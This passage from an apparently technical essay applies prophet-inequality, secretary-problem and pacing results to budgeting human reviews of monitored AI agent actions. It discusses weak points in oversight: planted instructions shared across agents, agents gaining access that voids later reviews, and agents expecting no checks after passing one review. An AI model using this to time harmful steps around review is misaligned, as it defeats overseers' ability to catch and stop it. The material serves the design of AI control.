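| 4 | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.759 |

The guarantees against the hindsight benchmark have little room to improve. Jiang and colleagues give a case with two reviews in which no policy obtains more than 0.627 of that benchmark. Jiang, Ma and Zhang (2022) prove in *Tightness without Counterexamples* that no fixed threshold has a better guarantee than the one in the fixed-threshold column, for any *k*. As *k* grows, the fixed threshold's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(log *k*/*k*), while an adaptive policy's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*k*.

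### Using a worst-case guarantee

These guarantees depend only on the number of reviews, so an organisation can use them before it has good data. For example, it can see that pooling reviewers gives a better guarantee. Ten teams with six reviews each can each guarantee 0.698 of their own benchmark with a fixed threshold, while one pool of 60 reviews can guarantee about 0.86 of a benchmark at least as large as the ten combined. If a policy with a correctly chosen threshold falls well below its guarantee over many days, either the overseer has the wrong distributions or the values are not independent.

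A worst-case guarantee usually underestimates how well a policy will do. The release-window policy was guaranteed 86% of the benchmark and obtained 95%, even though its most valuable actions came last.

The two-action example depends on a rare value far above all others, which a limit on values rules out. Correa and colleagues give new proofs of two older results for values with a known maximum. With one review and no action worth more than $1,000, the best fixed threshold has a regret of at most $250. If the benchmark is $900, close to the maximum, the threshold obtains at least $684, or 76% of the benchmark.

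With one review, the best possible guarantee also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.745, when values are independent and identically distributed. Molina, Gast and colleagues (2024), in *Prophet Inequalities*, compare the policy's single choice with the average of the two highest values instead of the highest alone, and the guarantee rises to about 0.966. Most of the worst-case loss therefore comes from days on which one action is worth far more than the second most valuable.

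Rare disasters don't necessarily produce such days, because the value of a review is an average over actions with the same monitor score. If the monitor gives a disastrous action the same 1% score as 19 harmless ones, all 20 are worth the same to review. Review values differ widely only if the monitor occasionally scores one action as far more dangerous than the rest, so a better monitor can bring the problem closer to the worst case.

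### When actions share a cause

All of these guarantees assume that the values of actions are independent, and there are many reasons to doubt this for agents. Hundreds of agents may run the same model with the same instructions. An attacker who compromises a software library, or plants an instruction in a document that many agents read, raises the risk of many actions at once. The proof for a budget of one review then fails at the step that treats an action's value as unrelated to whether the review is still available. Early warning signs may use up the review on the days when later actions matter most.

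If values can depend on each other in any way, the guarantee with one review falls to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions. An overseer can always achieve this by choosing in advance the position in the stream with the highest average value. Bayrak and colleagues prove that 1/*n* is also achievable under much more general limits on what the overseer can select.

Dependence between the outcomes of reviews is just as damaging. *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (2026) gives a case that can be adapted to oversight. Suppose an agent takes 11 steps. Stopping the first would prevent $100 of loss, and stopping each later step would prevent twice as much as stopping the one before. After each step, there is a one-half chance that the agent has gained enough access to make every later review useless. The overseer has only one review and can't tell whether this has happened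 without using it.

Stopping the third step, for instance, prevents $400 of harm when it works, but it works only a quarter of the time, so it prevents $100 on average. The average is the same for every other step, so the overseer can't do better by choosing when to review. Someone who knew when control would end could wait for the last step at which a review still worked, and would prevent $600 on average. As the number of steps grows, the overseer's share of that benchmark falls towards zero.

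Real dependence usually has some structure, and the kind of structure matters a great deal. Correa and colleagues study two simple forms in which a single hidden factor *Z* affects every value. The overseer knows the distributions of *Z* and of the individual parts of the values, but sees only the combined value of each action.

In the first form, *Z* is added to every value. An attacker who can read everything the agents write might, for example, add the same expected loss to each action. This weakens the guarantee only to a limited extent, because every review collects *Z* and only the individual part depends on which action is reviewed. If the threshold *T* is half the expected maximum of the individual parts, the policy collects, on average, at least the larger of *Z* and *T*. The benchmark averages *Z* + 2*T*. Since the larger of *Z* and *T* is always at least (*Z* + 2*T*)/3, the policy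 is guaranteed at least one third of the benchmark.

Two changes together raise the guarantee to 0.4. The policy reviews the last action if it has reviewed nothing else, since that at least collects *Z*, and it chooses its threshold at random, using 2*T* with probability 0.2 and *T* with probability 0.8. Correa and colleagues reach 0.41 with a finer analysis. They also show that no policy with a single threshold and a compulsory last choice can guarantee 0.475, but they leave open whether a different kind of policy could reach the one half that is possible when values are independent.

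In the second form, *Z* multiplies every value. This fits oversight better because the value of a review is also a product. For example, if someone gives the agents live credentials instead of test ones, every possible loss that day might be 50 times larger. Correa and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee more than 1/*n* in this form, so in the worst case the overseer can do no better than choose a position in advance.

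Estimating the day's scale from the first few actions and setting a threshold to match does not work, though it seems easy. The proof shows this in two steps. The first step spreads *Z* over so many orders of magnitude that the overseer learns almost nothing from the size of a value. An action worth $500 could be trivial or exceptional for that day. Only the ratios between values are informative, and *Z* cancels out of those.

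The second step makes the ratios uninformative as well. Each action has the same small chance of taking a top value so large that all other values are negligible. Otherwise its value comes from a range below the top, and that range shrinks towards the top on a logarithmic scale with each new action. Values therefore nearly always rise from one action to the next, and the policy can't tell a rise to another ordinary value from a jump to the top. A fall means the previous action almost certainly had the top value, but that action has already run. The policy picks a top value about as often as it would by choosing at random, while a choice made with hindsight would find one about *n* times as often.

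The same reasoning applies if the true values stay the same but the monitor multiplies all of the day's scores by an unknown factor. A constant bias does much less harm, since the overseer can learn it or set thresholds by rank.

### How much of the impossibility applies to oversight

The multiplicative result concerns a single selection. Even for two actions, the hard case in its proof uses values whose largest-to-smallest ratio has more than 150,000 digits. In the running example, the top class is worth 100 times as much as the lowest class with nonzero value. A smaller range could still seriously weaken the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish that such a range reduces it to 1/*n*.

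Outside information about the scale also restores a guarantee. Suppose the overseer knows from the day's access settings that *Z* lies between some number and twice that number. The overseer can set the half-benchmark threshold using the lower number and treat any excess as an unplanned increase in value. The result of Immorlica and colleagues on such increases then guarantees half of the lower benchmark, which is at least a quarter of the true one.

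The order of the actions also matters. If the individual parts are i.i.d., every order of the day's values is equally likely, whatever *Z* is, so the classical secretary rule finds the best action with probability at least about 0.37. The 1/*n* result requires distributions that change along the stream in a particular way, which an ordinary schedule is unlikely to match by accident.

With dozens of reviews, a shared cause may cost very little. Suppose a compromised library raises the average number of $1,000 actions from 10 to 110 on one day in ten. The hindsight benchmark is $15,000 on a normal day and $60,000 on a bad one, for an average of $19,500. The Budget-Ratio policy, with its cut-offs unchanged, would prevent about $19,300, because it stops using reviews on $100 actions as they run down. The static policy that reviews half of the $100 actions would prevent about $17,100, because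 it keeps reviewing them on bad days. The Budget-Ratio policy doesn't need to distinguish bad days from normal ones, because a $1,000 action is worth reviewing on both.

Immorlica and colleagues study a broader model in which each value is a weighted sum of independent causes. For one review, the best possible guarantee is, up to a constant factor, 1 divided by the smaller of two numbers: how many causes affect any one action, and how many actions any one cause affects.

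A single threshold can do far worse than this, even if each cause affects only two actions. Suppose that on 1% of days the first action is worth $100 for reasons unrelated to the next action. On another 0.01% of days, it is worth $100 because of a cause that will also make the next action worth $10,000. A threshold of $100 or less uses the review on the first action in both cases and misses the larger value, while a higher threshold never reviews the first action. With a long chain of *n* such actions, every fixed threshold obtains a share of only about 1/*n*.

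The policy can regain a guarantee by ignoring some actions. In this chain, if it considers only every second action, the remaining values share no causes, and the ordinary guarantee of one half applies to them. In general, if each cause affects at most *s* actions, the policy keeps each action with probability 1/*s* and applies a threshold to those it keeps. This guarantees at least 1/(2e*s*) of the benchmark, or about 4% when *s* is 5. That gives some protection against the worst case, but an overseer would hardly ignore four actions in five for such a low guarantee.

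More reviews help if each cause affects only a limited number of actions. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the guarantee approaches 1 as *k* becomes much larger than that number. Their policy divides the actions among groups at random, so that actions with a common cause are seldom in the same group, and gives each group its own share of the budget. However, the guarantee improves very slowly. Even if the unstated constant in their formula is 1, it reaches one half only with tens of millions of reviews. The theorem therefore supports the general approach but doesn't give a useful number for an overseer with 60 reviews.

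If a cause can affect any number of actions, extra reviews may not help at all. Immorlica and colleagues take a case that is hard for an overseer with one review and replace each action with *k* identical copies. An overseer with *k* reviews then faces essentially the same choice. A fleet of agents that all receive the same malicious instruction could similarly produce many near-identical actions that look worth reviewing shortly before a worse batch arrives.

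Other results limit which actions depend on each other but allow any form of dependence between them. If each action depends on at most Δ others, Correa and colleagues guarantee 1/(3(Δ + 1)) for one review. Their policy sorts the actions into groups with no dependent pairs, picks one group at random and ignores the rest. For agents that work in separate runs of five steps, Δ is 4, so the guarantee is 1/15.

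Dependence that appears only among three or more actions is much less harmful. When every pair of values is independent, *Pairwise-Independent Contention Resolution* (2024) reports a guarantee of about 0.414 for one review and shows that threshold policies can't exceed 0.472. With *k* reviews, the guarantee again approaches 1 as *k* grows, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as *k* to the power −1/5. *Limitations of Stochastic Selection with Pairwise Independent Priors* (2023) extends an earlier guarantee of one third to some problems that also limit how many items the policy can take from each group.

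Negative dependence makes the problem easier. If an attacker can use a stolen token only once, each harmless action makes it more likely that the harmful one is still to come, so an overseer who lets a low-value action through has better prospects afterward. Rinott and Samuel-Cahn proved that the best policy does at least as well under negative dependence as with independent values from the same distributions. For agents that share a model or a compromised library, positive dependence is more likely, so an overseer can't count on this benefit.

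### Reviewing a run instead of an action

The assumption that values add up also fails for steps within one agent run, even if the overseer knows every value exactly. If a harmful plan takes five steps and stopping any one of them defeats it, five successful reviews prevent only one loss.

Immorlica and colleagues point out a related failure in the usual proofs for one review. These proofs bound the benchmark by adding up every action's expected excess, but if *n* actions share the same value, which is rarely positive, that sum can be *n* times too large.

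Suppose the 20 actions in the top class belong to four runs of five steps. Each run has a 1% chance of carrying out a plan that would cost $125,000, and a review of any step exposes the plan 80% of the time. The first review of a run is worth $1,000. The second matters only if the first missed the plan, so it is worth $200, and the third is worth $40. These figures assume misses are independent. If the reviewer missed the plan because it looked legitimate, the next step will probably look legitimate too, and the later reviews are worth even less.

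An overseer who adds up separate values would review all 20 steps and 40 of the $100 actions, expecting to prevent $24,000 of loss, but would actually prevent about $9,000. Reviewing only two steps per run and using the other 52 reviews on $100 actions would prevent $10,000. That is about 11% more, but the overseer's larger error is overestimating how much protection the reviews provide.

Reviewing several actions together can also be worth more than reviewing each one separately. In Turan's example of a leaked secret, a reviewer who sees only one of the three steps may find nothing wrong, but might recognise the plan at once on seeing all three.

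An overseer could therefore treat the run as the unit of review. Each run has one value, so the overseer doesn't count the same loss at every step. Runs are also more likely than steps to be independent. With one review and independent runs of five steps each, the guarantee rises from 1/15 to 1/2, provided the overseer knows a run's value when deciding whether to review it.

That condition is hard to meet. At the start of a run, the overseer knows the task but not what the agent will do. By the end, the agent may already have taken a harmful step, too late for a review to prevent the loss. Holding every irreversible step until the end of the run would solve this, but it would delay the agent, and some later steps can't begin until earlier ones have taken effect.

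Reviewing a run also takes longer than reviewing a step. Suppose it takes 24 minutes instead of 8 and exposes a harmful plan 95% of the time. The review is then worth 0.01 × 125,000 × 0.95 = $1,187.50, or about $396 per 8 minutes. If reviewing a single step exposes the plan 80% of the time, the first 8 minutes spent on a step are worth $1,000, so reviewing steps is the better use of time. At 20%, they are worth $250, and reviewing the run is better. The two are about equal at 32%.

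Larger units also weaken the worst-case guarantee. The same working day covers only 20 run reviews, so Alaei's formula gives 0.79 instead of 0.87. Runs can also still share a cause. Agents that follow the same malicious instruction will carry it into every run they start, and an agent that hands parts of a plan to other agents spreads the plan over several runs.

A workable compromise is to let a single action trigger the review but show the reviewer the whole run up to that point. The reviewer can then recognise a plan that no single step reveals, while the gate still holds the next step. After the review, the policy should lower the value of later steps in the same run (to a fifth in the example above) until the agent does something the reviewer hasn't seen.

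A stricter version allows at most one review per run. Bayrak and colleagues prove that the guarantee of one half still holds under limits of this kind when all values are independent, but the values of steps within a single run are not independent. Under a strict cap, an agent that has just passed a review can also predict that nobody will check the rest of its run, so discounting later steps is safer than exempting them.

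## Setting a threshold without knowing the distribution

After a new model release, an overseer may have no past logs that resemble the coming day's actions. The monitor still scores each action, but nobody knows whether a $100 action will be among the day's best or one of hundreds like it. If the actions can arrive in any order, including the worst, an overseer with one review for *n* actions can guarantee only 1/*n* of the benchmark. If they arrive in random order, as in the secretary problem, the guarantee rises to about 0.37 of the benchmark.

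### One review in random order

The classical rule lets the first *m* actions through and then reviews the first one that beats them all. Gupta and Singla (2020), in *Random-Order Models*, derive the best *m*. The day's best action is at any given position *t* with probability 1/*n*. If *t* is greater than *m*, the rule reaches it with the review still unused only if the best of the first *t* − 1 actions was among the first *m*, which has probability *m*/(*t* − 1). Adding up over all positions after *m* gives

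chance of reviewing the best action = (*m*/*n*) × [1/*m* + 1/(*m* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1)] ≈ (*m*/*n*) ln(*n*/*m*)

This is largest when *m*/*n* is 1/*e*, and the chance is then also 1/*e*.

On a long stream, the overseer has the best chance of finding the day's best action by letting the early actions pass, then taking the next one that beats everything before it. If the action at position *i* beats all earlier ones, it is the best of the day's *n* actions with probability *i*/*n*, which rises through the day. The chance of finding the best action by waiting never rises, so the overseer should stop waiting once *i*/*n* exceeds it. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three candidates. Passing over the first, taking the second if it is better and otherwise taking the third finds the best candidate in three of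 the six possible orders, while a random choice finds it in two.

On a stream of 2,000 actions, the rule lets the first 736 through unreviewed. On 37% of days the best action is among them, and the rule then selects nothing for review.

The rule also has the wrong aim for most overseers. It maximises the chance of reviewing the single best action and counts any other choice as a failure, even one that is nearly as good. In the running example, about 20 actions a day are worth $1,000. If the rule breaks ties at random, it treats one of those 20 as the best and rejects most of the others, so the overseer uses the review on only 63% of days. Reviewing the first $1,000 action after the observation period would prevent $1,000 of loss almost every day. An overseer following the rule can't do this because they don't know in advance that $1,000 is the highest value they will see.

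### Many reviews in random order

With *k* reviews, the overseer wants the highest total, and a sample of the stream gives a better estimate of the right threshold. Kleinberg's 2005 algorithm uses this by splitting the stream in half repeatedly. *Hiring Multiple Temporary Secretaries* sets out the steps:

1. If there is only one review, use the classical rule.
2. Otherwise, toss a fair coin once for each action in the stream, and let the number of heads be the length of the first part.
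3. Run the same algorithm on the first part with half the reviews, rounded down.
4. In the second part, review every action that beats the (*k*/2)-th best value seen in the first part, until all *k* reviews are gone.

The threshold in step 4 depends on every action in the first part, including those nobody reviewed. With 60 reviews and 2,000 actions, the algorithm runs roughly as follows.

| Actions | Review an action if it beats | Most reviews used by the end |
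|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | (no reviews) | 0 |
| 24–62 | every earlier action | 1 |
| 63–125 | the best of the first 62 | 3 |
| 126–250 | the 3rd best of the first 125 | 7 |
| 251–500 | the 7th best of the first 250 | 15 |
| 501–1,000 | the 15th best of the first 500 | 30 |
| 1,001–2,000 | the 30th best of the first 1,000 | 60 |

Only the first 23 or so actions are certain to go unreviewed, compared with 736 under the classical rule.

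The guarantee is 1 − 5/√*k* of the benchmark, and the proof adds up the losses in the two parts. In random order, about half of the day's *k* best actions fall in the first part, and chance variation in that number loses about 1/(4√*k*) of the benchmark. In the second part, the number of actions above the threshold differs from *k*/2 by at most about √*k* on average, which loses another 1/√*k*. Running the algorithm on the first part with half the reviews causes a further loss. Together these losses come to less than 5/√*k*.

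For 60 reviews, the formula guarantees only 35% of the benchmark. Albers and Ladewig (2019), in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, note that it gives no guarantee for 24 reviews or fewer and exceeds 1/*e* only from 63. The guarantee is low mostly because the proof is loose. In the running example, with ties broken at random, Kleinberg's algorithm would prevent roughly $21,000 of the possible $24,000. Kleinberg also showed that every algorithm must lose a share of order 1/√*k* in the worst case, so only the constant multiplying 1/√*k* can be improved.

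Albers and Ladewig analyse a simpler rule. The overseer observes a fixed part of the stream, sets the threshold at the *r*-th best value seen, and then reviews the first *k* actions that beat it. With the best choice of observation period and *r*, the rule guarantees 0.41 of the benchmark with two reviews, 0.63 with 20 and 0.75 with 100. Their calculations suggest that the share rises steadily with *k*, so for 60 reviews it should lie between 0.63 and 0.75. In the running example, the overseer might observe 200 actions and use the sixth best as the threshold, since 6 in 200 is 3%. This would prevent about $19,500 of loss. The rule does worse than Kleinberg's algorithm here because the overseer reviews nothing in the first tenth of the day and never corrects a threshold based on only six actions.

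### Bursts

These rules require the early actions to be a fair sample of the day's actions, and with agents they often aren't. Agents work in runs, so similar actions arrive together, and people tend to start similar tasks at similar times.

Suppose all 20 of the $1,000 actions arrive among the first 100. The rule that observes 200 actions lets them all through, then sets its threshold at the sixth-highest value observed, which is $1,000. No later action reaches that threshold, so the rule reviews nothing all day and prevents no loss. If the $1,000 actions all arrive in a release window at the end of the day instead, Kleinberg's algorithm has about eight reviews left when the window opens, having used the rest on $100 actions.

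*Knapsack Secretary with Bursty Adversary* (Kesselheim and Molinaro, 2020) studies a stream in random order except for a limited number of items, which an adversary can place in bursts. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020) point out in *The Best of Many Worlds* that the algorithm must know how long the bursts last and that its guarantee counts only the items outside them. Excluding the bursts suits a seller who wants to ignore a flood of fake bids, but an overseer's burst may be the release window or the attack, and so contain most of the value. If the 20 most valuable actions all arrive in bursts, the algorithm is guaranteed only a share of the $6,000 that 60 reviews could obtain from the other actions.

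### What one past log is worth

An overseer usually faces the pure secretary problem for only about a day, because after that they have a log of the monitor's scores for every action.

A log of past actions can replace the observation period. Gupta and Singla note that a rule with a separate observation period requires only that the items in that period be a random sample, and later items can arrive in any order. If the sample comes from yesterday's log, the overseer can also start reviewing with today's first action.

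When the overseer can review only one action, a log of one past day gives as good a worst-case guarantee as knowing every distribution. Suppose today's actions are independent, possibly with different distributions, and yesterday's log contains one independent draw from each distribution. Azar, Kleinberg and Weinberg showed that such a log is enough to guarantee a constant share of the benchmark. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg then showed that a simple rule guarantees one half, the best possible share even when the overseer knows every distribution. Under this rule, the overseer uses the highest value in yesterday's log as the threshold and reviews the first action today that exceeds it.

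To prove this, we draw two values for each action and toss a coin to decide which belongs to yesterday and which to today. We then list all the values from largest to smallest.

- The hindsight reviewer obtains the *i*-th value on the list if it belongs to today and all *i* − 1 values above it belong to yesterday. This has probability 1/2^*i*.
- The rule obtains at least the *i*-th value if the first *i* all belong to today and the next belongs to yesterday, because that next value is then the threshold. This has probability 1/2^(*i*+1), exactly half as much.

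The coins are independent until the list reaches the second value of some action, which must belong to the opposite day from that action's first value. If every value above this second value belongs to today, it must belong to yesterday, so the rule obtains the value just above it with twice the probability given in the list. The extra amount is enough to cover half of what the hindsight reviewer can still gain at that point.

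The rule uses only the highest value in the log, so yesterday's actions don't have to be in the same order as today's. An overseer with 60 reviews could likewise use yesterday's 60th-highest value as a fixed threshold, but more than 60 actions would then qualify on about half of all days. The 50th-highest value leaves a margin. If yesterday was the same kind of day as today, this lower threshold prevents about $22,600 when the $1,000 actions are spread evenly and about $22,000 when they all fall in the release window.

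Yesterday's log is a fair sample of today's actions if the same models are doing a similar mix of tasks under the same monitor. The log from the same weekday last week is often the best match, since there may be many deployments on a Thursday and none on a Monday. The log should include every action the agents proposed, even those a reviewer blocked. It can become out of date if a new model takes more steps per task or chooses riskier commands, or if a new version of the monitor scores the same actions differently. Earlier logs also don't help predict the scores on the first day of an attack.

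An overseer can detect some of these changes early by counting the actions that pass the threshold. If the log implies that 3% of actions should pass, about 15 of the first 500 should do so. Chance alone would rarely produce 30, so an overseer who sees that many should stop relying on the log. Only reviews can show whether the chance of harm at a given score has changed.

### Pacing by shadow price

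A policy can also do without a sample and correct its threshold as the day goes on. Advertisers use this method, called pacing, to spread a budget over thousands of auctions. The threshold is an estimate of the shadow price of a review, the value that one more review would add. The policy reviews an action if its value exceeds the price, and then adjusts the price. In the simplest version that Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni analyse, the adjustment is

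new price = old price + η × (reviews just used − *k*/*n*)

and the price never goes below zero. Here η is the step size, and "reviews just used" is 1 or 0. In the running example *k*/*n* is 0.03. With a step of $20, the price rises by $19.40 after a review and falls by $0.60 after an action that the policy lets through. The following table shows an unusually busy stretch.

| Action | Value | Price on arrival | Decision | New price |
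|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $99.00 | let through | $98.40 |
| 2 | $100 | $98.40 | review | $117.80 |
| 3 | $0 | $117.80 | let through | $117.20 |
| 4 | $100 | $117.20 | let through | $116.60 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $116.60 | review | $136.00 |
| 6 | $0 | $136.00 | let through | $135.40 |
| 7 | $10 | $135.40 | let through | $134.80 |
| 8 | $100 | $134.80 | let through | $134.20 |

Two reviews in eight actions is far above the target of 3 in 100, so the policy stops reviewing $100 actions. The price falls back below $100 after 58 more actions without a review. The policy would still review any $1,000 action in that time.

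As long as the price stays above zero, its change since the start of the day equals the step size times the number of reviews the policy is ahead of schedule. So if the price starts and ends near $100, the policy used almost exactly 60 reviews. On an i.i.d. day, the policy prevents about $23,800 of loss, close to the Budget-Ratio policy's result, without knowing how common each class is.

That figure depends on a good starting price. A price that starts at zero has to climb to $100, and with a $20 step the climb puts the policy five reviews ahead of schedule. The budget then runs out after about 1,830 actions, and the total falls to about $22,500. With a $1 step, the price never reaches $100, and the reviews run out about halfway through the day. With a $200 step, the climb puts the policy only half a review ahead, but the price then falls by $6 for each action let through and often drops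 below $10, so the policy uses reviews on $10 actions. Starting each day at the previous day's final price avoids most of this and allows a small step.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni prove that for i.i.d. streams from an unknown distribution, a step size proportional to 1/√*n* keeps regret to order √*n* when the budget grows with the stream. No policy, even one that knows the distribution, can improve on that order for every distribution, because of cases like Kleinberg's example with a rare marginal class.

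The bound itself is useless for 2,000 actions a day. With 60 reviews and values up to $1,000, its constants give a maximum regret of about $1.57 million a day, far more than the benchmark of $24,000. At the same 3% budget and the same mix of values, the bound would become informative only above about eight million actions a day. The step size that minimises the bound, about $720, is also a poor choice here, because two reviews in quick succession would push the price above $1,000 and the policy would then let even the most valuable actions through without review.

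More usefully, pacing can't use up the budget very early, whatever actions arrive. The policy reviews an action only if its value exceeds the price, so if no action is worth more than $1,000, the price can never rise more than one step above $1,000. With a $200 step, the policy is therefore never as many as six reviews ahead of schedule, and the reviews last for at least the first 1,800 actions. With a $20 step, the limit is about 50 reviews ahead. A larger step therefore protects later actions better but leaves less room to review a genuine burst of high-value actions.

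### Drift and the worst case

Pacing aims to spend the budget evenly over the day, which works if the value is also spread evenly or arrives early enough. Suppose the release window falls in the middle of the day. With a $20 step, the policy reviews all 20 of the $1,000 actions, and the price rises to about $440. Over the next several hundred actions, the policy lets the $100 ones through without review until it is back on schedule, and it loses almost nothing. If the window comes last, pacing fails as the Budget-Ratio policy does and prevents only about $8,700 of loss.

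Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni prove guarantees for several milder departures from an i.i.d. stream:

- If the distribution varies through the day, regret grows by at most the largest value times the total deviation of each action's distribution from the day's average. An adversary who alters a few actions therefore adds only a few actions' worth of regret.
- If nearby actions are related but the connection fades quickly, regret is of order √*n* times a logarithm. This suits agents that work in short runs.
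- If the stream repeats a cycle of *q* actions, regret is of order √(*qn*) with a suitable step.

The result for cycles helps only if the budget covers many of them. If reviews reset every day, each budget covers one daily cycle, so the bound grows as fast as the stream. A monthly budget would cover about 20 working days, but a bad first week could use up the reviews for the rest of the month.

If an adversary chooses every value, pacing guarantees only *k*/*n* of the benchmark on a long stream. In the running example that is 3%, or $720 on a day with a $24,000 benchmark. Reviewing 60 actions at random guarantees the same share, since each of the day's best 60 actions then has a 3% chance of being reviewed. Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023), in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, prove a similar fixed-share guarantee, against a weaker benchmark, for the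 case where values become visible only after acting.

If values can be anything, no policy can guarantee more than *k*/*n* of the value obtainable with hindsight. Suppose the 2,000 actions are divided into about 33 blocks of 60, each far more valuable than the one before, until at some unknown point the values drop to zero for the rest of the day. Someone with hindsight would use all 60 reviews on the last valuable block. The overseer doesn't know which block that is and can do no better than reserve about two reviews for each, which is 3% of 60.

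This construction needs about 33 levels of value, each far above the one before. The running example has only three classes with any value, and reserving 20 reviews for each class, with no sharing between classes, works much better there. The hindsight reviewer can review at most three times as many actions from any class as this policy does, so the policy obtains at least a third of the benchmark, whatever order the actions arrive in and however common each class is. On an average day in the running example, it prevents about $20,400, no matter when the $1,000 actions arrive. An overseer who uses a few broad classes therefore has a worst-case guarantee that a finely graded score would not provide.

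### Spending plans

Low regret is impossible when the overseer can't tell whether to use reviews now or save them. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "spend-or-save" dilemma. Suppose an overseer has 60 reviews for the day. The morning brings 60 actions worth $500 each to review, and the afternoon brings either 60 actions worth $1,000 each or nothing of value. Each review used in the morning loses $500 if the afternoon is valuable, and each review saved loses $500 if it isn't. Using 30 reviews in the morning gives the smallest worst-case regret, which is $15,000. Doubling the number of actions and reviews doubles that regret.

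A forecast can resolve the dilemma. A spending plan sets how many reviews the policy should aim to use in each part of the day, and the pacing policy replaces the constant *k*/*n* in the price adjustment with the planned number of reviews per action for the current part. For the release window at the end of the day, a plan might allow 35 reviews for the first 1,900 actions and 25 for the 100 actions in the window. With a $20 step, the price then falls by about $0.37 for each action let through before the window and by $5 for each one let through during it. The table compares this plan with the other policies, using approximate figures and the same $20 step for pacing.

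| Policy | $1,000 actions spread evenly | $1,000 actions in the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg's algorithm | $21,000 | $13,000 |
| Yesterday's 50th-highest value as threshold | $22,600 | $22,000 |
| Pacing with an even budget | $23,800 | $8,700 |
| 20 reviews reserved for each class | $20,400 | $20,400 |
| Pacing with the 35 and 25 plan | $22,200 | $23,200 |

The plan loses about $1,600 on a day without the expected late window and gains about $14,500 on a day with one. An overseer who expects a late window on more than about one day in ten should therefore use the plan.

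The plan can come from a single past log. In *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample*, Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023) find the threshold that would have used exactly the budget on the logged day. They record when that threshold would have spent the budget and use those times as today's targets. For *n* actions, their policy's regret is of order √*n*, up to logarithmic factors, if the log has one draw from each action's distribution. Earlier work needed about *n* log *n* draws from each distribution. For 2,000 actions a day, that would mean more than 40 years of daily logs.

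They also show why the policy should follow the logged timing instead of reusing the logged threshold. With their method, regret grows smoothly with the distance between the two days' distributions, measured by how far values would have to move to turn one into the other. With a fixed threshold, even a small shift can cause a large loss. Suppose yesterday's threshold admitted half of the $100 actions, and a monitor update now values them all at $101. All of them now pass the threshold, so the budget runs out before the release window opens, and the overseer prevents about $6,000 of loss. A pacing policy would raise its threshold by about a dollar and continue almost unchanged.

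Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, take the plan as given and allow values to change arbitrarily. They compare their policy with the best one that keeps to the plan's target, on average, at every action. The regret is of order √*n* divided by the plan's smallest target, so the guarantee is weak if the plan allows almost no reviews in some period. A modified version of the policy keeps regret to order *n*^(3/4) even with such a plan. Neither result shows that the plan is good, because the comparison policy follows the same plan and also saves nothing for the release window if the plan doesn't.

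Requiring the comparison policy to match the plan at every action is also stricter than an overseer needs, because a review that comes a few actions late does little harm. Braverman and colleagues (2025) therefore allow any comparison policy that spends almost evenly. They measure its distance from even spending by how many reviews would have to move and how far, and regret grows with the square root of that distance. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the largest number of reviews by which a policy is ever ahead of or behind the plan. If that number is at most *D* for each of *F* candidate policies, and the overseer sees values before deciding, regret against the best candidate is of order *D*√(log *F*), however long the stream is. If a policy stays five reviews off the plan throughout a 2,000-action day, the 2025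 measure is 10,000, which has a square root of 100, and the 2026 measure is 5.

The 2026 result assumes that the policy can take a fraction of an item, such as half of a review. When each choice is all or nothing, as it is for an overseer, the bound gains a term of order √*n*. For 2,000 actions with values up to $1,000, that term is about $45,000 before any constants, which exceeds the benchmark. Switching freely between rules can also use up the budget too fast, even if each rule stays close to a common plan. Suppose one rule reviews every odd-numbered action and another every even-numbered one. Their review counts never differ by more than one, but an overseer who always follows whichever rule is reviewing uses up the budget twice as fast as either rule would. The 2026 algorithm therefore has to control how fast it uses the budget as well as its regret.

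### When a forecast helps

A more ambitious overseer could forecast the rest of the day and recompute the plan at regular intervals, a method called model predictive control. *Learning to Spend* (Pathak, Shyamal and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on simulated marketing budgets in 12-week trials. The predictive controller forecast the return on spending and replanned the rest of the trial every week. The simpler alternative divided the budget according to the previous year's pattern and carried any surplus or shortfall forward.

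When returns were stable or drifted at random, forecasting made results 0.3–0.4% worse. When returns fell by the same percentage every week, in every quarter, the effect of forecasting depended on how steep the fall was.

| Weekly fall in returns | Gain from predictive control |
|---|---|
| 5% | −3.2% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 15% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 14.0% |

The controller gained by moving money to the early weeks, when each unit of spending earned more. When that return fell by only 5%, moving money earlier brought too little gain, and the simple rule did better.

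These percentages don't carry over to oversight, because marketing returns level off smoothly as spending rises, while the value of reviews falls in steps from one class to the next. The conditions for a gain probably do carry over. A release window at the same time every day is a predictable pattern and a strong one. In the running example, reviewing the average action inside the window is worth about 30 times as much as reviewing one outside it. An overseer could plan for the window without a forecasting model. If the mix of tasks drifts from week to week with no pattern, a plan from a recent log and a self-correcting threshold should do about as well as a forecast. A forecast also doesn't help with a new kind of attack, because past logs don't show when it will come. For that, the overseer needs reviews that ordinary actions can't use up, such as the 20 reserved for the top class.

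## Reviews that take unequal time, actions that can wait, and queues

In the running example, one person does 60 reviews in a 480-minute day, spending eight minutes on each. In practice, a reviewer may need half a minute to judge a one-line command and 20 minutes for a long script. The real budget is then the reviewer's time, and the policy should rank actions by the loss prevented per minute of review.

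### Value per minute

Suppose every $1,000 action takes 20 minutes to review and every $100 action takes half a minute. Reviewing the $1,000 actions prevents $50 of loss per minute, while reviewing the $100 actions prevents $200 per minute. In the time it takes to review one $1,000 action, a reviewer could check 40 of the $100 actions and prevent $4,000 of loss.

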